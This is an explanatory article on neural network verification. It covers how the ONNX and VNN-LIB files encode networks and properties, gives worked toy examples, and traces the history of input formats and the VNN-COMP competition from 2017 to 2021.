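# ONNX and VNN-LIB: the shared input formats of neural network verifiers

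## What a verifier is asked, and what the two files contain

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check computer systems. A neural network verifier tries to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set, or to find an input on which it does not. The user supplies the network and a statement of how it should behave. Since 2021, the field's annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), has required the network as an ONNX file and the statement as a VNN-LIB file. Facebook and Microsoft announced ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, in September 2017 as a way to move networks between machine learning frameworks and into products. VNN-LIB is a small language that verification researchers derived from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of an older family of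 reasoning tools.

### The question

A trained network is a fixed function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$ that takes a list of $n$ numbers and returns a list of $m$ numbers. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one score per class. The networks in ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, take five measurements of two aircraft (a distance, angles and speeds), and their output selects one of five pieces of advice to the pilot, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

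A property of a network requires that whenever an input satisfies a condition $P$, the output satisfies a condition $Q$. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software, in which the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The other standard example is robustness, where $P$ restricts the input to a small neighbourhood around one known input. In the version that *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses for classifiers, $Q$ requires every input in that neighbourhood to get the same label as the known one. Accurate networks often fail this requirement, because altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change its label. No finite set of test images can rule out such changes.

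*MUC-G4* (2025) writes the verification problem in two equivalent ways. In the first, the verifier must decide whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

In the second, it must decide whether any $x$ satisfies

$$P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x)).$$

Verifiers use the second form, searching for an allowed input that produces a forbidden output. Finding one disproves the property. This form also suits existing satisfiability methods, which look for values that make a formula true. The two forms are equivalent because a property holds for every allowed input exactly when no allowed input violates it. The query is the formula given to the verifier, written so that any input satisfying it violates the property.

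The negation is easy to get wrong, and VNN-LIB leaves it to whoever writes the file, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. For a digit classifier given an image of a 3, the property requires the score for 3 to beat the score for each of the other nine digits, which gives nine comparisons joined by "and". The query needs the nine reversed comparisons joined by "or", because the property is violated if even one other digit scores at least as high as 3. If the person writing the file forgets to negate the property, the verifier will search for an input that the network classifies correctly, find one immediately, and report it as a violation.

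### The answers

A toy network is enough to show what can come back. It has two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + 0.5), \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Let $P$ allow any $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and let the property be $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$. The query then asks for an allowed input with $y_1 + y_2 > 2$. The input $(1, 0)$ is one, since it gives $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$. A verifier should answer *sat*, for "satisfiable", and return $(1, 0)$ as a counterexample, a concrete input that anyone can run through the network. If the property is instead $y_1 + y_2 \le 3$, no violation exists, because the sum never exceeds 2.5. The right answer is *unsat*, and the property is proved. (The words can trip up a newcomer: *unsat* is the good news.)

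A verifier may also answer *unknown* or run out of time. The user learns nothing about the network from either outcome. Both are common, and better engineering cannot fully prevent them, because the problem is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every case. Part of the difficulty is visible in the toy network, where each $\max$ is either at zero or above it, which makes four combinations to consider. With $k$ such units there can be up to $2^k$ combinations.

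A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches *sat* or *unsat*. In practice, a verifier can be sound without being complete, mostly because methods that need less computation replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that if every point of the larger set satisfies the output condition, so does every output the network can produce.

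In the toy network, plain interval arithmetic puts $y_1$ between 0 and 1.5 and $y_2$ between 0 and 2, so the sum is at most 3.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove $y_1 + y_2 \le 3$. $y_1$ reaches 1.5 only when $x_2 = 0$, while $y_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for both outputs depending on the same $x_2$. A verifier that stopped here would return *unknown*, so it would be sound but not complete. Splitting the inputs at $x_2 = 0.5$ is enough to prove the property. The upper bounds on $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both 1.5 on the lower half, and 1 and 2 on the upper half, so the sum is at most 3 on each. This is a small example of branch and bound, which many of the leading verifiers do on a far larger scale, often on graphics processors.

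Entries in the 2026 competition show both kinds of shortfall. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes each team's description of its entry. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and returns *unknown* if the bounds are inconclusive. SobolBox samples the network at many points, improves on the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and returns *unsat* if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. That range can be too small, since a worse output may lie between the samples, and SobolBox's author describes the *unsat* results as "high-confidence but unsound".

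In the competition, an instance consists of one network, one property file and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A correct *sat* or *unsat* scores 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and *unknown*, a crash or a timeout scores nothing. The organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that answered *sat*, because it can produce a counterexample. There is no comparably simple check for *unsat*, which is why soundness matters so much in this field.

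### The ONNX file

An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of operators, where an operator is one type of computation step, such as a matrix multiplication. The toy network needs three of them. Stripped of its binary encoding, the file amounts to this:

```
input    X : float32[1,2]
stored   W : float32[2,2] = [[1, 2], [-1, 1]]
stored   B : float32[1,2] = [[0.5, -1]]

M = MatMul(X, W)
S = Add(M, B)
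Y = Relu(S)

output   Y : float32[1,2]
```

MatMul multiplies the input by a table of weights, which gives $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2$. Add shifts these by 0.5 and −1. Relu applies $\max(0, x)$ to each element, as ONNX's *Relu* page defines it. ONNX's introduction to the format builds a linear regression from MatMul and Add. Adding Relu turns it into a single network layer, and a deep network is largely a long series of such layers.

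Each line that computes something is a node, which lists the names of the values it reads and produces. When one node reads a value that another produces, such as `M` above, the shared name forms the edge between them. The ONNX specification forbids cycles and requires the nodes to be ordered so that every value exists before a node reads it. A program can therefore evaluate the file from top to bottom, though special operators exist for loops and conditionals. Except for models that draw random numbers, the specification treats a network in use as a function without memory, expected to return the same output whenever it gets the same input. Otherwise, $f(x)$ in the verification question would have no definite value.

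The values that flow along the edges are tensors, which generalise vectors and matrices to any number of dimensions. A tensor consists of a flat list of values and a shape, and the length of the list must equal the product of the dimensions in the shape. A small colour image might have the shape [1, 3, 224, 224], meaning one image, three colour channels, 224 rows and 224 columns. All elements of a tensor share one type, such as `float32` (32-bit floating-point numbers) or `int64` (64-bit integers). ONNX never converts between types automatically, so the graph must contain an explicit conversion node to add an integer tensor to a floating-point one.

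The weights are also tensors, and a stored tensor is called an initializer in ONNX. The weights are usually in the same file as the graph, so the file can be shared without the framework that produced it, a convenience that Microsoft's documentation stresses. For very large networks, the specification also allows the weights to be stored in a separate data file.

ONNX's list of operators changes over time, and each numbered version of the list, with its definitions, is called an opset. Every ONNX file declares the opset it uses, which matters to verifiers because the number fixes what each operator name means. For example, `Add` changed in opsets 6, 7, 13 and 14, so it has its version 7 meaning in a file that declares opset 12 and its version 14 meaning in a file that declares opset 15. ONNX's versioning rules require the number to increase whenever an operator is added, removed or changed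 in behaviour, even if the change only lets the operator accept one more element type.

The opset number has risen steadily, from 1 in ONNX 1.0 to 25 in version 1.20. In April 2026, Fehlner (2026) announced opset 26 in *ONNX v1.21.0 Released*, and ONNX's *API Reference* already lists opset 28, with version 1.23. A program that reads ONNX files is supposed to support every operator in the declared opset or reject the file. Few verifiers come close to supporting every operator, because for each one they need a way to reason about whole sets of inputs, whereas an ordinary runtime only computes one output from one input.

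### SMT-LIB, and a problem split over two files

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true given the rules of some background theory, such as arithmetic on the real numbers. SMT-LIB, an initiative that began in 2003, gives these solvers a common language, whose current definition is Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*. Its syntax comes from the programming language LISP: everything sits in brackets with the operator first, so that $x \le 1$ becomes `(<= x 1.0)`. The designers chose this to make files easy for programs to parse, at some cost to human readers. A typical script declares its variables, asserts formulas that must all hold together, and ends with the command `(check-sat)`, to which the solver replies `sat`, `unsat` or `unknown`. Most SMT solvers accept the language, and the initiative maintains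 a library of more than 400,000 benchmarks, from which an annual competition, SMT-COMP, draws its problems. (In SMT-LIB a benchmark is a single script, whereas in VNN-COMP it is a whole set of instances.)

SMT-LIB can express a neural network verification problem directly. Here is the toy network with the property $y_1 + y_2 \le 3$, where `ite` means "if, then, else":

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real) (declare-const x2 Real)
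(declare-const h1 Real) (declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y1 Real) (declare-const y2 Real)

; allowed inputs
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))

; the network
(assert (= h1 (+ (- x1 x2) 0.5)))
(assert (= h2 (- (+ (* 2.0 x1) x2) 1.0)))
(assert (= y1 (ite (> h1 0.0) h1 0.0)))
(assert (= y2 (ite (> h2 0.0) h2 0.0)))

; a violation
(assert (> (+ y1 y2) 3.0))
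(check-sat)
```

The correct reply is `unsat`. The script contains the whole problem, so anyone with the SMT-LIB standard can work out what it means.

A VNN-LIB property file uses this bracketed syntax but has no counterpart to the four lines under "the network". It constrains the inputs and outputs, and the function that connects them is in the ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe this separation as deliberate, because it lets the verifier work on the same file that a product would run instead of a translation of it. The toy script is such a translation, and an inexact one, because it declares real numbers where the ONNX file has 32-bit floating-point numbers. Size is another reason to use two files, since an SMT-LIB script would have to spell out every parameter, and one network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. Separate files can also be reused,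 as in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which pairs 45 networks with 10 property files to make 186 instances.

A property file has no truth value of its own. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as a function that takes the networks and returns whether some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true at once. The same property file can therefore be *sat* with one network and *unsat* with another. Its meaning also depends on two standards, VNN-LIB and ONNX. The verification community does not control ONNX, which keeps changing and describes its operators in prose, without a formal semantics. Two verifiers that load identical files are solving the same problem only if they interpret both formats alike. Roy and colleagues therefore want every verification task to record both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, which people sometimes leave out.

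## 2017 to 2020: each verifier with its own input format

Reluplex and Planet, two verifiers from 2017, could not load the same files, so a researcher who wanted to compare them first had to write conversion software. The same was true of most pairs of verifiers until about 2020. The ACAS Xu benchmark, released with Reluplex, illustrates the work involved.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built it around a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advice. The table takes more than 2 GB of memory, a concern for avionics hardware that has to pass certification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that neural networks can replace the table and use less than 3 MB.

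The table has seven inputs. The developers picked five fixed values for the previous advice and nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, then trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. Its five outputs are scores for the five pieces of advice, and the advice with the *lowest* score is chosen, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

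Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1, for example, requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The first four properties each apply to between 36 and 45 networks and the last six to one network each, which makes 171 pairs of a property and a network. (The competition's version has 186 instances, which matches applying each of the first four properties to all 45 networks.) Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 networks in about four and a half days of total computing time and ran out of time on the other four. On property 8 it found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Other groups wanted to use the networks too, because they were small enough to attempt but hard enough to separate good tools from bad ones.

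### Converting a benchmark by hand

The networks came as NNET files, a plain-text format for fully connected ReLU networks that dates from 2016. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) explains that each property had its own custom version of Reluplex, with the conditions in the program's source code rather than in a property file. Anyone with a different verifier had to convert 45 networks, which a script can do, and re-encode ten properties, which takes some understanding of what they mean.

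Units are one complication. Katz and colleagues state the properties in feet, radians and feet per second, whereas the networks expect rescaled numbers. A later tutorial, CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, re-encodes property 1 for a platform that passes problems on to several verifiers:

| Property 1 as published | On the network's scale |
|---|---|
| distance at least 55,947.691 feet | between 0.6 and about 0.68 |
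| no condition on the two angles | each between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| own speed at least 1,145 feet per second | between 0.45 and 0.5 |
| other aircraft's speed at most 60 feet per second | between −0.5 and −0.45 |
| score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | at most about 3.99 |

The distance figures correspond to subtracting about 19,791 feet and dividing by about 60,261. The right-hand column also includes limits missing from the published property, such as the upper limit of 0.68 (60,760 feet). Whoever converts the property has to know the full range of each input to fill in these limits. An error in any of these numbers produces a different problem under the same name, and the error would not be apparent from the verifier's answer.

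Property 6 allows one angle to lie in either of two separate ranges, so a tool that accepts only one range per input has to treat it as two problems.

The first comparisons required converting files in both directions. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) compared Reluplex and Planet with their own methods in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Their published code, oval-group's *PLNN verification*, has one script that converts the ACAS Xu files into RLV, Planet's format, which holds the network and the property together. Another script converts Planet's benchmark on collisions between simulated vehicles into NNET files. The code also includes a modified copy of Reluplex, because the original could not run all the experiments.

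Planet's benchmark has a network with max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of a group of values. NNET has no way to store this, but ReLU units can imitate it, since

$$\max(a, b) = b + \max(0,\; a - b).$$

Shriver and colleagues describe a converted version of the benchmark that replaces the max pooling with a series of ReLU layers. The converted network computes the same function but has a different structure, so a verifier's running time on it may be a poor guide to how the verifier would handle the original.

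By 2021 the situation had improved for networks and hardly at all for properties. Shriver and colleagues listed what 13 verifiers accepted:

| Verifier | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | NNET | in the source code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | RLV |
| MIPVerify | its own Julia interface | its own Julia interface |
| Neurify | its own variant of NNET | in the source code |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly (together called ERAN) | part of ONNX, or two formats of ERAN's own | ERAN's Python interface |
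| Marabou | NNET or part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
| nnenum | part of ONNX | its own Python interface |
| VeriNet | part of ONNX, or Neurify's variant of NNET | its own Python interface |

Seven of the 13 verifiers could read at least some ONNX files, but they supported different operators: 22 in ERAN, 15 in nnenum, and 12 each in Marabou and VeriNet. A user who had written a property for Marabou had to write it again for nnenum.

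Some benchmarks were hard to reuse. Neurify came with 200 properties of a network for a self-driving car, including changes in brightness and contrast, which few other benchmarks covered. The network was in Neurify's own format, and the properties were written in its code. Shriver and colleagues call it a "potentially great benchmark" that no other verifier had used. They also could not find any available copy of the benchmarks from MIPVerify's evaluation.

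### CAMUS: from ONNX to SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB was an obvious candidate for a common language. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed combining it with ONNX. They were mainly interested in networks that learn from simulated images, where the simulator's settings determine exactly what is in each picture. One could then try to prove, for instance, that a network detects every pedestrian the simulator can generate. To state such properties formally, they needed the network as a logical formula, so they wrote a tool, ONNX2SMT, to produce one.

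The tool reads an ONNX file, converts it to an internal representation and writes out an SMT-LIB script. SMT-LIB has no built-in tensors, so every element of every tensor becomes a separate variable. Each weight becomes an exact fraction, such as −5585077/33554432. The user adds the property to the end of the script by hand. In the paper's example, the inputs are small black-and-white images in which white pixels are obstacles, and the network should raise an alert if there is an obstacle in the bottom half. The user writes constraints that every pixel is 0 or 1, that at least one pixel in the bottom half is white, and that the network fails to raise the alert.

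This took care of converting the network. Users still had to write the property by hand, though now in a language with a published standard. The bigger difficulty was solving the resulting SMT-LIB script. Girard-Satabin and colleagues gave no experimental results, promising them for a later version, and earlier evidence was discouraging. Katz and colleagues had given four general SMT solvers eight simple problems on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each, while Reluplex solved all eight. Specialised verifiers were much faster because they worked directly with the network's structure, which an SMT-LIB script breaks up into a long list of equations. None of the 13 verifiers in the table above took SMT-LIB as input.

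### DNNV: one problem, translated for each verifier

Shriver and colleagues left the verifiers as they were and wrote a translator, DNNV. The user gives it a network in ONNX, a property, and the name of one of the 13 verifiers. The property is in DNNP, a small language inside Python that they designed because they saw no standard to adopt. For the image of a 3 from the previous section, a robustness property might look like this:

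```
from dnnv.properties import *

N = Network("N")
a = Image("three.npy")
r = Parameter("radius", type=float)

Forall(z, Implies(a - r < z < a + r,
                  argmax(N(z)) == argmax(N(a))))
```

Here `argmax` picks the class with the highest score. The user writes the property itself, and DNNV negates it, so the user can't forget to. The radius is a parameter that the user sets when running the tool. The file can import the same Python code that prepared the training data, which makes it much less likely that the inputs are rescaled incorrectly. However, another program needs Python, and whatever packages the file imports, to interpret the property.

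After loading the files, DNNV simplifies the network with seven kinds of rewriting, which replace rare operators with common ones or remove them. In the toy network of the previous section, it would merge MatMul and Add into one operator, Gemm, which does both. A more useful case is batch normalization, which shifts and rescales values using statistics from training. If the layer before it computes $Wx + b$, the two steps together are

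$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,(Wx + b - \mu) + \beta \;=\; \Big(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma} W\Big)x + \Big(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}(b - \mu) + \beta\Big),$$

where $\gamma$, $\sigma$, $\mu$ and $\beta$ are stored constants. The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with different weights, so verifiers without batch normalization, such as Neurify and Marabou, can handle the result.

The next step changes the property into a form that the chosen verifier accepts. MIPVerify, for example, only checks whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer. DNNV first negates the property and splits the result into alternatives, each of which becomes a separate problem. (The nine comparisons for the image of a 3 would give nine problems.) Within one alternative, the conditions on the output $y$ have the form $Ay \le c$. DNNV then adds two layers to the end of the network:

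$$h = \max(0,\; Ay - c), \qquad z_1 = h_1 + \dots + h_k, \qquad z_2 = 0.$$

If the output meets every condition, and so violates the property, all the $h_i$ are zero and $z_1 = z_2$. Otherwise at least one $h_i$ is positive and $z_1 > z_2$. The verifier therefore only has to check whether a two-class classifier always scores the first class higher.

With the toy network and the property $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$, there is one condition and $h$ is essentially $\max(0,\, 2 - y_1 - y_2)$. The input $(0, 0)$ gives $h = 1.5$, so it satisfies the property. The input $(1, 0)$ gives $h = 0$, which is the violation found earlier. The formula for $h$ is not exact because a violation needs a sum strictly greater than 2, while $Ay \le c$ allows equality. DNNV therefore moves $c$ down to the next number that the computer can represent. The correctness proof depends on this step, which works for floating-point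 numbers but not for real numbers, since a real number has no next number.

Finally, DNNV writes the network and the property in the verifier's own format, runs the verifier and reports *sat*, *unsat*, *unknown* or an error. If the answer is *sat*, DNNV checks the counterexample by running it through the network. Connecting all 13 verifiers took about 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines of code. Planet needed the most, at 437.

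To measure how much DNNV helped, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from the verifiers' own publications and checked which verifiers could run on which. They excluded 24 of the 247 verifier-benchmark pairs because the verifier could not handle the networks' activation functions. Of the other 223, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. With DNNV, Planet could run on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum on 13 instead of 1.

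These figures count a verifier as able to run on a benchmark even if it would time out on every problem. They are good evidence that incompatible files, more than any limit of the algorithms, had kept verifiers from running on each other's benchmarks. One of the remaining gaps was Planet's vehicle collision benchmark, which DNNV did not support because ONNX could not express the benchmark's max pooling in its original form.

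### The VNN-LIB initiative

A translator needs new code for every new verifier, but with a standard, the verifiers' developers do that work. Shriver and colleagues cite the Verification of Neural Networks Library (VNN-LIB) as a 2019 work by Guidotti, Barrett, Katz, Pulina, Narodytska and Tacchella. Katz and Barrett had already worked on Reluplex, and Barrett was also an author of the SMT-LIB standard. Pulina and Tacchella had published on neural network verification as early as 2010, when the networks being verified had at most 20 hidden units.

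*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) lists several precedents for VNN-LIB. They include SMT-LIB, TPTP for automated theorem provers, SATLIB for Boolean satisfiability and QBFLIB for Boolean formulas with quantifiers. Demarchi and colleagues credited these problem libraries and their associated competitions with much of the progress in those fields, and hoped for the same in neural network verification.

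They also recognised that the comparison is weak because neural networks are more complicated than Boolean formulas and their descriptions less standardised. SATLIB could rely on DIMACS, a simple text format, because a Boolean formula is easy to write down. VNN-LIB relied on ONNX to describe networks, but the draft that Shriver and colleagues examined covered only 17 ONNX operators, and only networks with a single flat list of inputs and a single flat list of outputs. They correctly considered it less expressive than DNNP. They objected more strongly to SOCRATES, a rival proposal from 2020 that put the network and the property in one JSON file, because it required new conversion tools and checking many properties of one large network meant storing the network many times.

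### The first competition

The first VNN-COMP took place in 2020, before any of these formats were standard. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller et al., 2023) describes it as a "friendly competition" with no winner, meant to help the field begin agreeing on common problems and find out what it could standardise. Eight teams took part: ERAN, MIPVerify, nnenum, NNV, Oval, PeregriNN, Venus and VeriNet.

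The five benchmarks fell into three categories. Two used fully connected ReLU networks: ACAS Xu and a benchmark based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One used networks with smooth activation functions (sigmoid and tanh), and two used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The largest network had 855,600 parameters. Only one team entered all three categories, and each tool ran on three benchmarks on average.

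Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware and reported the results. The machines had between 4 and 40 CPUs and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, and Brix and colleagues call the results "incomparable" for that reason. On file formats, they say only that the event began with "little standardization" and that a standard format for networks and properties came with the second edition. Without a standard format, a gap between two teams' times could come from the algorithms, the machines or the way each team had prepared the problem, and readers could not tell from the published times how much each contributed.

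## 2021: the competition requires ONNX and VNN-LIB 1.0

In their 2020 call for participation, the organisers of VNN-COMP scheduled a discussion of VNN-LIB for that July's workshop. A year later they made the format compulsory. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021), all networks came as ONNX files and all properties as VNN-LIB files, and the organisers ran every tool themselves instead of collecting times from the teams. Demarchi and colleagues published their description of the language only in 2023. They call the competition's version preliminary, and their description does not match the competition's practice everywhere.

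### What a property file contains

A file starts by declaring a real-valued variable for each of the network's inputs and outputs. The inputs are `X_0`, `X_1` and so on, and the outputs are `Y_0`, `Y_1` and so on, so an ACAS Xu file has `X_0` to `X_4` and `Y_0` to `Y_4`. The rest of the file consists of assertions, which must all hold at once. Most of them use conditions like these:

| Condition | Meaning |
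|---|---|
| `(<= X_0 0.5)` | the first input is at most 0.5 |
| `(<= Y_0 Y_1)` | the first output is no greater than the second |
| `(>= (+ (* 2.0 Y_0) (* -1.5 Y_1)) 3.0)` | $2y_0 - 1.5y_1 \ge 3$ |

The words `and` and `or` combine conditions, and either can contain the other.

All three conditions are linear, so they are easy to store as numbers. *TorchVNNLIB*, a converter that turns property files into numerical arrays, rewrites every condition in the form $b + a \cdot v \ge 0$, where $v$ is the list of variables. The last condition in the table becomes $b = -3$ and $a = (2, -1.5)$. A file without `or` then becomes a lower and an upper limit for each input, plus a matrix with one row for each output condition, which is the form many verification algorithms start from.

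Images need an extra convention, because their pixels sit in a tensor with several dimensions and VNN-LIB 1.0 only has individual variables. Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations. The one they recommend keeps all the indices, as in `X_0-2-1`. The other numbers the elements consecutively, and they specify row-major order, in which the last index changes fastest. However, the formula they print for an element with indices $i_1, \dots, i_n$ in a tensor with dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ is

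$$k = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \Big(\prod_{p=1}^{l-1} d_p\Big)\, i_l,$$

which makes the *first* index change fastest. In a tensor with two rows and three columns, the element in row 0, column 1 is `X_1` according to the text and `X_2` according to the formula. Someone who generated an image benchmark from the formula would attach most of the limits to the wrong pixels, and the file would still load without an error.

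They also require the variable names to match the names of the input and output tensors in the ONNX file. Roy and colleagues describe a looser convention, in which any variable whose name starts with X is an input and any variable whose name starts with Y is an output, regardless of the tensor names in the ONNX file.

### The file describes the violation

Bak and colleagues state the rule that gives a file its meaning: the assertions describe a counterexample.

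The example in Demarchi and colleagues' paper shows how easily one can get this wrong. A cruise control network takes the car's speed, its speed relative to another car and the distance between them, and it returns an acceleration. The property reads

$$0 \le x_0 \le 50, \quad -50 \le x_1 \le 50, \quad 0 \le x_2 \le 150, \quad -3 \le y_0 \le 1.$$

The last part is the *safe* range, so a user who copied all four parts into a competition file would have forgotten to negate it. The file should instead constrain the acceleration to be below −3 or above 1.

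Others have made the same mistake when explaining the format. TorchVNNLIB's documentation says that `(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))` requires the first output to be at least as large as the second. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, also treats an output condition as a requirement on the network. Under the competition's rule, both conditions describe what must *not* happen. The mistake does no harm inside TorchVNNLIB, which only converts the conditions for a verifier to check, but a newcomer who learned to write files from either explanation would write every property backwards.

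### A two-input example

Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes:

$$y_0 = \max(0,\; x_0 + x_1), \qquad y_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_0) + 0.2.$$

At the input $(0.6, 0.3)$ the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the network chooses class 0. The property is that it still chooses class 0 if each input changes by at most 0.1. The complete property file is:

```
; the two inputs
(declare-const X_0 Real)
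(declare-const X_1 Real)

; the scores for class 0 and class 1
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

; each input within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.3)
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.7))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))

; violation: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

Within these limits, $x_0 + x_1$ is at least 0.7, so $y_0$ is too. The difference $x_1 - x_0$ is at most −0.1, so the maximum in the second formula is always 0 and $y_1$ is always 0.2. No input can satisfy the last assertion, so the answer is *unsat* and the property is proved.

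For a radius of 0.4, only the four limits change:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.2))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.7))
```

The input $(0.2, -0.1)$ is now allowed, and its scores are 0.1 and 0.2. The network assigns it to class 1, so the answer is *sat* with this input as the counterexample. The violations all lie in a small triangle at that corner of the square of allowed inputs, where $x_0 + x_1 \le 0.2$. The triangle covers 1/128 of the square, so 100 random points would all miss it about 46% of the time.

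The answer changes at a radius of 0.35, where both classes score exactly 0.2 at the corner $(0.25, -0.05)$. The tie counts as a violation because the assertion uses `<=`. VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express a query for this threshold directly, so a user has to narrow it down by writing a separate file for each radius. DNNP, DNNV's property language, allows the radius to be a parameter.

Benchmark authors do something similar to find radii that are neither too easy nor too hard. For each image in its 2021 benchmark, the team behind the OVAL verifier searched for the largest radius at which a standard attack failed to find a counterexample and the smallest radius at which a simple proof method failed. It then chose a radius two thirds of the way from the smaller of these two radii to the larger.

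### Why robustness needs "or"

With two classes, one comparison is enough. With more, the "and" in the property becomes an "or" in the query, as with the image of a 3 in the first section. If $t$ is the correct class,

$$\neg \bigwedge_{i \ne t} (y_t > y_i) \;=\; \bigvee_{i \ne t} (y_t \le y_i).$$

For that image, the output part of the file is a single assertion with nine alternatives:

```
(assert (or
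  (<= Y_3 Y_0) (<= Y_3 Y_1) (<= Y_3 Y_2)
  (<= Y_3 Y_4) (<= Y_3 Y_5) (<= Y_3 Y_6)
  (<= Y_3 Y_7) (<= Y_3 Y_8) (<= Y_3 Y_9)))
```

Separate assertions must all hold at once. If the file used nine of them instead, the verifier would search for an image on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 3.

If we add a third class that always scores 0 to the two-input example, the network is still not robust at radius 0.4, because $(0.2, -0.1)$ still gets class 1. With the separate assertions `(<= Y_0 Y_1)` and `(<= Y_0 Y_2)`, a violation would need $y_0 \le 0$, but $y_0$ never falls below 0.1 in this region. A sound verifier would therefore answer *unsat*, and the user would believe that the network was robust. This mistake is worse than forgetting the negation, which at least produces a suspicious result on almost every file.

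Other properties need separate assertions. Under property 3 of ACAS Xu, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Since the lowest score wins, a violation is an input for which `Y_0` is no greater than any of the other four outputs. Expressing this takes four assertions and no `or`. In the Marabou team's 2021 benchmark, the verifier only has to determine whether an attacker can change an image's label to one particular wrong label, so one comparison is enough.

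An `or` can also apply to the inputs. Property 6 of ACAS Xu, with its two separate ranges for one angle, fits into a single file this way. Another 2021 benchmark, on database indexing, has a network that predicts where a database stores a given key. Its property is a list of paired intervals, and any key in an input interval must produce a position in the matching output interval. Each alternative in the query therefore has to mention both inputs and outputs, as in this sketch with invented numbers:

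```
(assert (or
  (and (>= X_0 0.0) (<= X_0 1.0) (>= Y_0 5.0))
  (and (>= X_0 1.0) (<= X_0 2.0) (>= Y_0 9.0))))
```

Most files are simpler than this. By TorchVNNLIB's count, about 58% of the properties in the 2024 competition had no `or` at all, and another 24% had one only in the output conditions. When both the inputs and the outputs have alternatives, a verifier may have to consider every combination. For example, two input regions and nine wrong labels make 18 smaller problems.

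### The instance list and the scripts

Each benchmark includes a list that gives the network, property file and time limit for each instance. One ACAS Xu instance pairs the network `ACASXU_run2a_4_2_batch_2000.onnx` with `prop_2.vnnlib` and allows 116 seconds. At that limit, the benchmark's 186 instances take just under six hours in total, which is the cap for each benchmark.

Each team also had to supply scripts that install its tool and run it on one instance, given the network, the property file and the time limit. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) also mentions a preparation script, which a tool can use to convert the files before the run. The organisers could then start every tool with the same commands. Brix and colleagues recall that installation in 2021 often took some debugging back and forth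 with the teams. For 2022 the organisers built a website where teams could submit their code, have it installed and tested on a fresh rented machine, and follow the output live. They also required the installation scripts to be fully automatic, including acquiring any software licences.

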